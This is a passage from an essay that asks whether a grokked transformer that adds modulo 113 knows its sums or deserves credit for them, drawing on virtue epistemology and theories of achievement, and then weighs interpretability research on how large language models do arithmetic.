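| True belief | it is true, and the model believes it, believes whatever follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it |
| Justification | it is true, the model believes it, and the model's inference is partly interpretable |
| Knowledge as basic | the model's "knowledge bank" includes it |
| Virtue | it is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief is motivated only by truthfulness |
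| Prediction | the model probably has a coherent true belief in it, and in the relevant statements that follow from it |

Under these definitions, a model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. In this thin sense, the finished network believes that 40 + 90 is 17, because it gives the wrong answers almost no probability. It also does fairly well on justification, because researchers can interpret much of its inference, and on prediction, because it gets related sums such as 90 + 40 and 41 + 89 right.

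The virtue-based definition, from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is harder to meet than Sosa's, which counts good eyesight as a virtue. Zagzebski treats intellectual virtues as properties of persons that aim at goods such as truth. Nothing in the addition network looks like a motive, so truthfulness can't be its motive.

But the tests that Fierro and colleagues discuss for this definition don't measure motives either. One would use interpretability research to distinguish recalling a fact from guessing it. Another discards answers that a model still gets right when critical parts of the question are removed, since these are probably guesses. The addition network would do well on such tests, but this would show that its answers manifest a competence, not that it cares about the truth. Fierro and colleagues call it an open question how to test for acts of intellectual virtue.

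They also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers. Of the philosophers, 62% agreed with the virtue-based definition, more than agreed with any other. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. When asked whether language models could in theory, 33% said no and 24% said yes. Only 22% denied that non-human entities can know things.

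Only about 53 philosophers took the survey, and its questions were about language models, which produce statements. We can't tell from it what they would say about a network that only adds. But the results give defenders of the network a reason not to base their argument on the word "knowledge", since even people who favour a virtue-based definition may refuse to apply it to machines.

The network also lacks what Sosa calls reflective competence. He distinguishes a judgment from the guess of a quiz contestant, who tries to give the right answer but doesn't expect to be right through competence. Someone who makes a judgment tries to be right through competence, which requires assessing the risk of error.

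Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies this distinction to a self-driving car. The car has learned to drive, has sensors that monitor its condition and has trained in many kinds of traffic, so a safe trip home can be apt. A human driver can also consider whether it would be safer to walk, whereas the car will try to drive home if a passenger tells it to. Anneborg concludes that such a machine can have first-order knowledge but cannot know "full well".

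The car has sensors to detect a flat tire, but the addition network has nothing comparable. Its probabilities are an incomplete guide to its reliability. Removing one of the circles shrinks the right answer's lead, but if someone gave 55 the coordinates of 56, the network would answer 55 + 71 with 14 and assign that answer the same probability it normally does for 56 + 71. It couldn't detect the error or decline to answer.

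This rules out knowing full well, but the network's answers can still be apt, as Diana's reckless shot was.

### Shuffled names

The last objection is that 17 is only the name people give to one of the network's 113 outputs. Nothing in its one-hot inputs shows that one position stands for 40 and another for 90.

The names of the numbers matter little, because a network can learn the addition table exactly as well when shuffled letters replace them. With modulus 5, for example, let D, A, E, B and C stand for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let ∘ stand for addition. The sums 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 then become A ∘ E = B, A ∘ C = D and B ∘ C = E.

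This can be established without an experiment. Before training, each symbol gets random starting weights that don't depend on its name. For any run on the original table, there is an equally likely run on the shuffled one in which the symbols swap their starting weights. Every later step is then the same apart from the swap, so the delay before generalization is the same too.

If the *answers* are shuffled instead, so that each pair gets a random one, the table has no pattern left and the network can only memorize it, as Varma and colleagues' networks did. So the network depends on the table's pattern, not on the symbols' names. The pattern is cyclic, which means that at least one symbol, repeatedly combined with itself, produces all the others before it recurs.

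Even the complete table doesn't determine which number each symbol stands for. In the example with letters, we could double every number, so that D, A, E, B and C stand for 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3. The three sums become 2 + 4 = 1, 2 + 3 = 0 and 1 + 3 = 4, which are all true modulo 5. Tripling or quadrupling the numbers works too. With modulus 113, there are 112 such readings, one for each non-zero multiplier. Only the symbol for 0 always keeps its meaning, because combining it with any symbol gives that same symbol.

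Instead of numbers, the symbols could stand for the positions of a wheel with 113 teeth. The network would then be combining turns of the wheel, but its weights and the evidence that it uses circles would be the same.

People choose what the symbols stand for, but the network's behaviour determines which choices make it an adder. There are 120 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 4 to the five letters, and only four of them make every sum in the table true. For the full network, the number of possible assignments has 185 digits, and only 112 assignments make every sum true.

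The competence that remains is the ability to combine any two of 113 symbols according to a cyclic table. The network can still succeed or fail at this, because for a pair it never saw in training, only one of the 113 symbols fits the pattern, regardless of what the symbols are called.

Suppose a clerk learns the table of letters without knowing that they stand for hours on a five-hour clock. The clerk deserves credit for getting the right letter, but not for knowing what time it will be. If a colleague translated hours into letters and back, the two together could tell the time. The researchers' list pairing numbers with symbols serves the same purpose as the colleague's translation. Freeborn calls such links "bridge principles" and requires them to connect a system's internal model to its target. The list contains no sums, so all the combining still happens in the network.

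Some philosophers of mathematics hold that a number is just a place in a structure, and on their view the network is not missing much. Others would reply that people also use 17 to count things, which the network can't do. On either view, "adds modulo 113" accurately describes the network once we specify how to read its symbols.

### Whether an easy sum can be an achievement

Kieval (2023), in *Artificial achievements*, makes a stronger claim about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kieval argues that the win has the essential features of an achievement and is directly attributable to the program.

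This section uses Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement. In her summary in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Reaching the top of Mount Everest on foot is an achievement, but getting there by helicopter isn't. Difficulty also varies between people, so tying one's shoelaces is an achievement for someone with only one arm, though it normally isn't.

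Kieval emphasizes that machine learning systems often succeed through novel processes that even their designers don't understand. This is similar to the reply that nobody put the addition algorithm into the network. But researchers have since worked out much of how the network adds, and it would be odd if the network deserved less credit because of their discovery. If Kieval's argument is to cover the addition network too, it must depend on the designers not having supplied the method, whether or not they now understand it.

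Difficulty is the main obstacle to crediting the network. Von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) explains that Bradford measures difficulty by the performer's effort and counts only effort above a certain intensity. The network does the same fixed amount of calculation for every pair of inputs, and nothing in it corresponds to trying harder. Karlan (2023), in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence*, doubts that even AlphaGo's task was difficult for it in any obvious sense, since it can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. He also gives 3 + 5 as an example of a sum too easy to be an achievement, but grants that it might be hard for a creature with a different kind of mind.

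Learning to add may not have been difficult enough to count as an achievement for the network. Bradford says that learning to drive is an achievement, although ordinary driving isn't, and the network did take around 10,000 epochs to generalize. But each epoch was one routine update, and on Bradford's account a long series of small efforts doesn't add up to a difficult task. Addition was also among the easiest operations for small transformers in the comparison by Furuta and colleagues.

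We could also measure difficulty by how much effort others would need. Von Kriegstein argues that we need some such measure because, if only the performer's own effort counts, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile was for a struggling third-grader. By this measure, AlphaGo's win looks much more like an achievement, because a person would need years of work to beat Lee Sedol. The addition network's success still wouldn't qualify, since a schoolchild can subtract 113 from 130. Kieval's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to this network, even if it is right about AlphaGo.

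Bradford's competence condition is also a problem. According to von Kriegstein, it requires the performer to have enough justified true beliefs about how the activity brings about the product. Even if we grant the network thin beliefs about sums, it has no beliefs about how it adds. Karlan raises the same doubt about AlphaGo, but prefers to explain competence by a performer's capacities and dispositions, as Sosa does. The addition network can meet that version of the condition.

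The choice between these versions also affects Sosa's theory of knowledge. Bradford argues that knowledge can't be an achievement, because achievement already requires knowledge in the form of competence, so the definition would be circular. If a competence is a disposition with a basis in the performer, the definition isn't circular. The addition network is a useful example because we can describe its competence in full without attributing any knowledge to it.

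Bradford also thinks that achievements are valuable because they exercise characteristically human capacities, above all reason and the will. Kieval infers that artificial achievements might have no value. The addition network doesn't exercise a will when it outputs 17, and its answer isn't an achievement in Bradford's sense. But credit for a success doesn't require difficulty. Someone who drives home on an ordinary day arrives safely through skill at driving, even though the drive is too easy to be an achievement by Bradford's standard.

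## What the case does not show about large language models

Grokked modular addition networks do not show that when a large language model answers that 36 + 59 is 95, it has probably calculated the sum and deserves the credit. Language models are also transformers that learned from examples, but the case shows only that training can turn a transformer that recalls its answers into one that calculates them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes part of the broader inference. It suggests that longer training can move a model "from memorization to understanding" without new data, and describes this as relevant to language models because developers are running out of good text.

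The inference doesn't work as it stands, because what one network learned to do doesn't establish how another network produced a particular answer. Power and colleagues trained the same kind of network on division and on a polynomial, and it never generalized on the polynomial. A language model might also have learned to add and still have recalled this particular sum. To support the inference, someone would have to show that language models learn in much the same way as the addition network, or find similar mechanisms inside them, and researchers have looked for both.

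### One pass instead of thousands

Nanda and colleagues trained their network 40,000 times on each of about 3,830 sums. The network fitted all of them for most of the run, so weight decay had thousands of epochs to replace stored answers with a method that needed smaller weights. Developers usually train a language model for about one pass through a large collection of text. The model keeps getting new text, so there is no long period in which it has almost nothing left to learn from its examples and weight decay causes most of the change in its weights.

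In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization under these conditions. They took ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion weights, at evenly spaced points in its training. In each of four areas (mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry), they compared 10,000 passages of training text with 10,000 test questions. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low.

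Li and colleagues found that different groups of passages settled at different times, so there was no single moment at which the model had memorized its text and then began to generalize. The model's answers to the test questions most similar to each group became reliable only after that group had settled, and this delay was longest for the groups that settled last. The researchers call this "local grokking".

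The name suggests a closer match with the addition network than the evidence supports. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in a single pass, the loss on a passage can become low before the model has trained on it. The model can't have memorized text it hasn't seen, so some of what they count as memorization is already a kind of generalization. They also grouped the test questions by when the model's answers became reliable, which guaranteed a jump in each group's accuracy, so only the timing of the jump is evidence. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) add in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that each snapshot of the model needed extra fine-tuning before testing, so it's unclear how much of the pattern comes from the original training.

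In each layer, OLMoE sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss had settled, different passages began to take more similar routes through the experts. The more similar the routes were, the better the model did on the tests, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98, although each correlation rests on at most ten snapshots. The similar routes suggest that the model uses some of the same computation for different passages, but they don't show what the experts compute.

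Muckatira and colleagues came closer to recreating the held-out pairs of modular addition. They trained small language models, with 35 to 130 million weights, on web text for 2,000 steps, then tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing is right half the time. For each pair, the team checked whether the crucial phrase ("Paula references" or "Paula reference") appeared word for word in the training text.

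For five of the six types of grammar that suited the method, the main model's accuracy on phrases that had occurred reached 80% before its accuracy on the others did. The lag was 100 to 900 steps, depending on the type of grammar and the training run, and random divisions of the same sentence pairs rarely produced lags as long. The sixth type showed no lag. The team had already set aside 46 of the 67 types in the test set because the models learned them too early or never learned them well.

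The lag seems real, but it is much weaker than grokking. The addition network got every training pair right while it failed on most of the others, whereas these models were only somewhat better on the phrases they had seen. Muckatira and colleagues also stress that a model can see many examples of a rule without seeing a particular phrase that follows it. A model that has never seen "Paula references" has seen many other singular nouns followed by verbs ending in *s*. The lag may also arise because phrases that occur in web text tend to contain common words, which a model probably learns sooner. The random divisions matched only the sizes of the two groups, so they don't rule this out.

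One of their observations matters for any language model. The loss on the training text fell smoothly throughout, but the models improved on different types of grammar at different times, so the overall loss alone couldn't have shown when they learned any particular rule.

A delay in a learning curve would not show what caused it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* treats fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and doing well on new data as three separate events, and warns that the gaps between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

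### Why size makes the comparison harder

Language models are also far larger than the addition network, and size affects whether generalization is delayed at all. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. They estimated that each weight could store about 0.785 bits. With modulus 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, so roughly 55,000 weights should be enough to memorize them. Many networks above that size generalized at once instead of memorizing first.

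Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalizing and memorizing. They measured how long a network takes to generalize on division, and how long a network of the same size takes to memorize an equal amount of random answers. Larger networks did both faster, but size sped up memorization more. Small networks therefore generalized before they could memorize, while larger ones memorized first and generalized after a delay. The size at which the two times were equal predicted well which moduli would need larger networks before a delay appeared, but it overestimated those sizes by about 48%.

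The delay became rare with larger moduli. For 193, 197 and 199, no network size produced a delay in every one of the ten runs. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' result for modulus 401, where their network generalized without a delay.

Song and Ye studied only small transformers, and their formulas need new settings for each task and training method, so nobody can use them to predict what a language model will do. But their results show that a network doesn't have to go through delayed generalization, or grokking. A language model could learn a general method without any visible delay, so the absence of grokking in its training wouldn't show that it relies on stored answers.

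### How language models add ordinary numbers

Looking inside the models is a more direct approach, and several teams have done this for ordinary, non-modular addition. They disagree about what they found, and none of the models they examined in detail is newer than 2024.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, mainly studied GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased as prompts such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then got 99.74% of held-out sums right.

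They also found waves inside the language model. Long waves favour numbers close to the right answer. Short waves, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, favour numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the period. For 15 + 93, the long waves favour numbers around 108, while the short ones favour even numbers and numbers ending in 8. The next closest numbers ending in 8 are 98 and 118, so an estimate less than 5 away from the right answer is enough to pick out 108.

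The held-out score is weaker evidence against recall than it would be for the addition network. Zhou and colleagues held these sums out of the further training, but GPT-2-XL had already trained on a large amount of web text, which may have contained many of them. The model's intermediate layers provide better evidence. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the model's top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. We would expect this from a calculation that starts with an estimate, but not from looking up a stored sum.

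Even for addition, the method that one transformer learns from scratch is a poor guide to what another will learn. Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on addition from random starting weights. It was less accurate and used only the long waves, but it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums once they gave it number embeddings from a language model trained on ordinary text. Nanda and colleagues' much smaller network learned its circles without pretrained embeddings.

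In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose an account closer to the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J from 2021, Pythia-6.9B from 2023 and Llama 3.1-8B from 2024, without training them further. On the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively.

According to this account, the models represent a number by its position on circles with 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps and along a line. Combining a circle with a line gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The line is useful because ordinary sums don't wrap around. On a circle with 100 steps, 8 and 108 are at the same point, but they are far apart on the line. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix of the sum and produces the answer from it.

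Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by giving GPT-J a prompt with the wrong number and replacing its internal state for that number. They used either the model's own state for the right number or the state predicted by their helix formula, and measured how much each raised the score of the right answer. At its most effective layer, the model's own state raised the score by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers.

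This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses such representations, but the evidence about how it combines them is weaker. The researchers could not isolate the trigonometric step that turns two helices into the helix of the sum. Their formulas for individual neurons recovered about 75% of the performance of the real activations, whereas replacing 433 neurons with formulas left the modular addition network's accuracy unchanged. The account also fits Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, less well than it fits the other two.

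*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reaches a different conclusion about some of the same models. It studies GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and argues that they use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. For example, one neuron in the smaller Llama 3 model responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond when a number is even or when the result has a certain remainder. No single rule gives the answer, but together they usually give the right answer the highest score.

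For each of the four basic operations, the team selected the 3,200 most important neurons in the smaller Llama 3 model and matched 91% of them to a rule of this kind. Removing the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems.

The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds whenever the result is even follows a simple rule, but its response is also a wave with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use waves and regard them as one part of a larger mixture. The disagreement is about whether that mixture amounts to an algorithm. Stage-by-stage replacement tests settled the corresponding question for the addition network on every held-out pair, but no comparable test has settled it for the language models.

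Beckmann and Queloz describe another such mixture, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, answered 36 + 59. One mechanism estimated the sum at about 92, a second computed that it ends in 5, and a third computed that its last two digits are 95. The estimate and the last digit would be enough, since 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of errors in multiplication, reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in other language models.

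Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training. Its rules accumulated gradually from step 23,000, the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last snapshot. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The model could have switched methods before step 23,000, but after that it showed nothing like the addition network's shift from memorizing answers to using an algorithm.

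### Whether a bag of heuristics can be a competence

A collection of rules can count as a competence even if it isn't a single neat algorithm. By the minimum standard we applied to the addition network, a learned competence must cover cases whose answers the learner never received. A rule about results between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of problems, and a good enough collection of such rules could solve many that never appeared in the training text. The addition network, too, gets the right answer only by adding up its neurons' contributions.

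GPT-J gets about one sum in five wrong, but a competence can be unreliable, since even good archers sometimes miss. Nikankin and colleagues found that the smaller Llama 3 model's errors arose because its rules supported the right answer slightly less strongly than usual, not because it lacked relevant rules. If so, the same disposition produces the model's successes and failures, and the successes can still manifest it.

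It is harder to show that a large language model didn't recall a particular answer. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a training set that covers much of the internet may include most of them, so researchers can't treat 36 + 59 like a pair held out of training. To conclude that the model calculated the answer, they have to trace how it produced it or use numbers so large that the exact sum is unlikely to have appeared anywhere.

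### When a logic circuit loses the vote

For most tasks, a language model has more than one way to reach an answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe the model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that range from verbatim recall to general procedures. These mechanisms mostly run in parallel, with little central control. Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise.

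A large language model can combine several pathways to recall even a simple fact. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football, while the name raises the score of basketball and lowers the scores of the alternatives.

Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly processes the logical form of an argument, but that mechanisms sensitive to the argument's content can override this circuit. A model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruits than an equally valid one that uses absurd premises to conclude that some apples are institutions.

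Suppose a model correctly accepts the argument about fruit. The model has a logic circuit, but this doesn't show that its answer is right because of the circuit, since the content mechanisms would have favoured the same answer even if the argument had been invalid. The half-trained addition network has the same problem of overdetermined answers, but in the language model the mixture of mechanisms remains after training ends. Researchers can separate the effects of the circuit and the content mechanisms by testing invalid arguments that sound sensible and valid ones that sound absurd, or by removing each mechanism in turn.

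Cruder separations are possible across a whole model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a method by Merullo and colleagues that distinguishes weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed verbatim recitation and the recall of facts, but largely preserved logical reasoning. This suggests that some of the model's successes don't depend on its stored text, but it doesn't identify the method behind any of them.

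Freeborn's related "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is about deep learning in general. Freeborn proposes that networks often have real understanding, but that it consists of many fragments, each reliable in a limited area. The fragments often divide up a subject differently from how a scientist would, and few general principles connect them. The addition network is an exception, since one method covers its whole table.

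Freeborn doesn't extend the analysis to large language models, because that would need separate evidence on whether a model understands language and whether this gives it an understanding of the world that the language describes. Even "Put together 15 and 93" raises both questions, because a model has to recognize the sentence as a request for a sum before it can add, whereas the addition network never has to work out what its task is.

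### From one small network to a whole model

Researchers have not managed to analyze a whole language model the way they analyzed the addition network. Nanda and colleagues' network has about 220,000 weights and 512 neurons, while GPT-J has six billion weights and more than 450,000 neurons. Testing GPT-J's neurons one at a time would have taken too much computation, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used an approximation to estimate which ones mattered for addition. When they kept the top 1% and set the rest to their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums.

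The number of possible inputs is an even bigger obstacle. A researcher can run the addition network on all 12,769 pairs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than six quintillion possible inputs of just four tokens, so nobody can test them all. Any claim about its general behaviour has to rest on a sample or on an explanation of how it works.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, Anthropic's tools can automatically extract circuits for particular prompts, and have done so for tasks such as planning a poem and suggesting a medical diagnosis. A circuit for one prompt has the right scope for questions of credit, which concern one answer at a time, but it doesn't show how far the underlying competence extends.

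Researchers can also identify many of the parts a model works with. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a concept in a language model rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to find patterns across many neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found millions of these patterns, called features, in Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in different languages. When Anthropic strongly amplified this feature, the model described itself as the bridge, so the feature affects the model's answers.

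Features make a model easier to interpret, but we can know what each part responds to without knowing what method the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the neurons they selected in Llama 3, but researchers still disagree about whether such models use an algorithm to add.

### Competence that nobody has explained

The absence of such an analysis doesn't show that language models lack competence, since the modular multiplication networks could multiply before Nguyen found the waves in them.

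Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against another shortcut to a negative answer. Because developers train language models to predict the next token, critics sometimes infer that this is all the models do. Millière and Buckner call this inference the "redescription fallacy" because it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. The addition network, for example, was rewarded in training only for giving the right answer a high probability, and it learned to compute that answer by adding angles.

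Some answers would be strong evidence of competence even if nobody knew how the language model had reached them. Suppose a model gives a long, correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. It can't have memorized the proof, because none existed. Luck is not a serious explanation either, since every step has to be right. The model presumably uses many theorems it learned in training, but it can remember those and still work out the new proof itself.

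It may be less clear what has the competence when a large language model proves a theorem. If many copies of the model search for the proof together, the success may manifest the competence of the whole system, including whatever checks and selects their attempts, more than that of any single copy. If the key idea comes from a mathematician's work, some of the credit belongs to that person, although the model still has to turn the idea into a complete proof.

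A large language model that can prove a new theorem may still recall the answer to 36 + 59 instead of calculating it. Its competence in mathematics also doesn't show how it answers a question in medicine, so each kind of answer needs its own evidence.

### What carries over from the small network

Nanda and colleagues' network shows that a transformer trained on examples can learn a general method that nobody programmed into it, and can produce correct answers by using that method. This refutes the claim that such networks can only store and recombine their training examples. The case doesn't show how often larger models learn general methods, or for which tasks.

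Researchers can also apply the standard of evidence used for the grokked network to language models, piece by piece. Millière and Buckner give two examples from grammar. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs stand next to each other, and the models still applied the rules of agreement when many words came between them. Because the team controlled the training text, the sentences with separated subjects and verbs served as something like the held-out pairs in modular addition. Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal states, and its verb agreement got worse, so the model had been using that information. Neither experiment explains a whole model, but together they come much closer to showing competence in one rule than a high test score does.

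The network's perfect score on the training sums at epoch 2,000 was not evidence that it could add. A language model's score can mislead in the same way if the test questions, or very similar ones, were in its training text. Millière and Buckner note that some models succeed on a benchmark and then fail when someone changes the questions in trivial ways. They add that a model can also have a competence and still fail a test for unrelated reasons. Before crediting a model with an ability, a researcher therefore has to vary the questions and, where possible, check what inside the model produces the answers.
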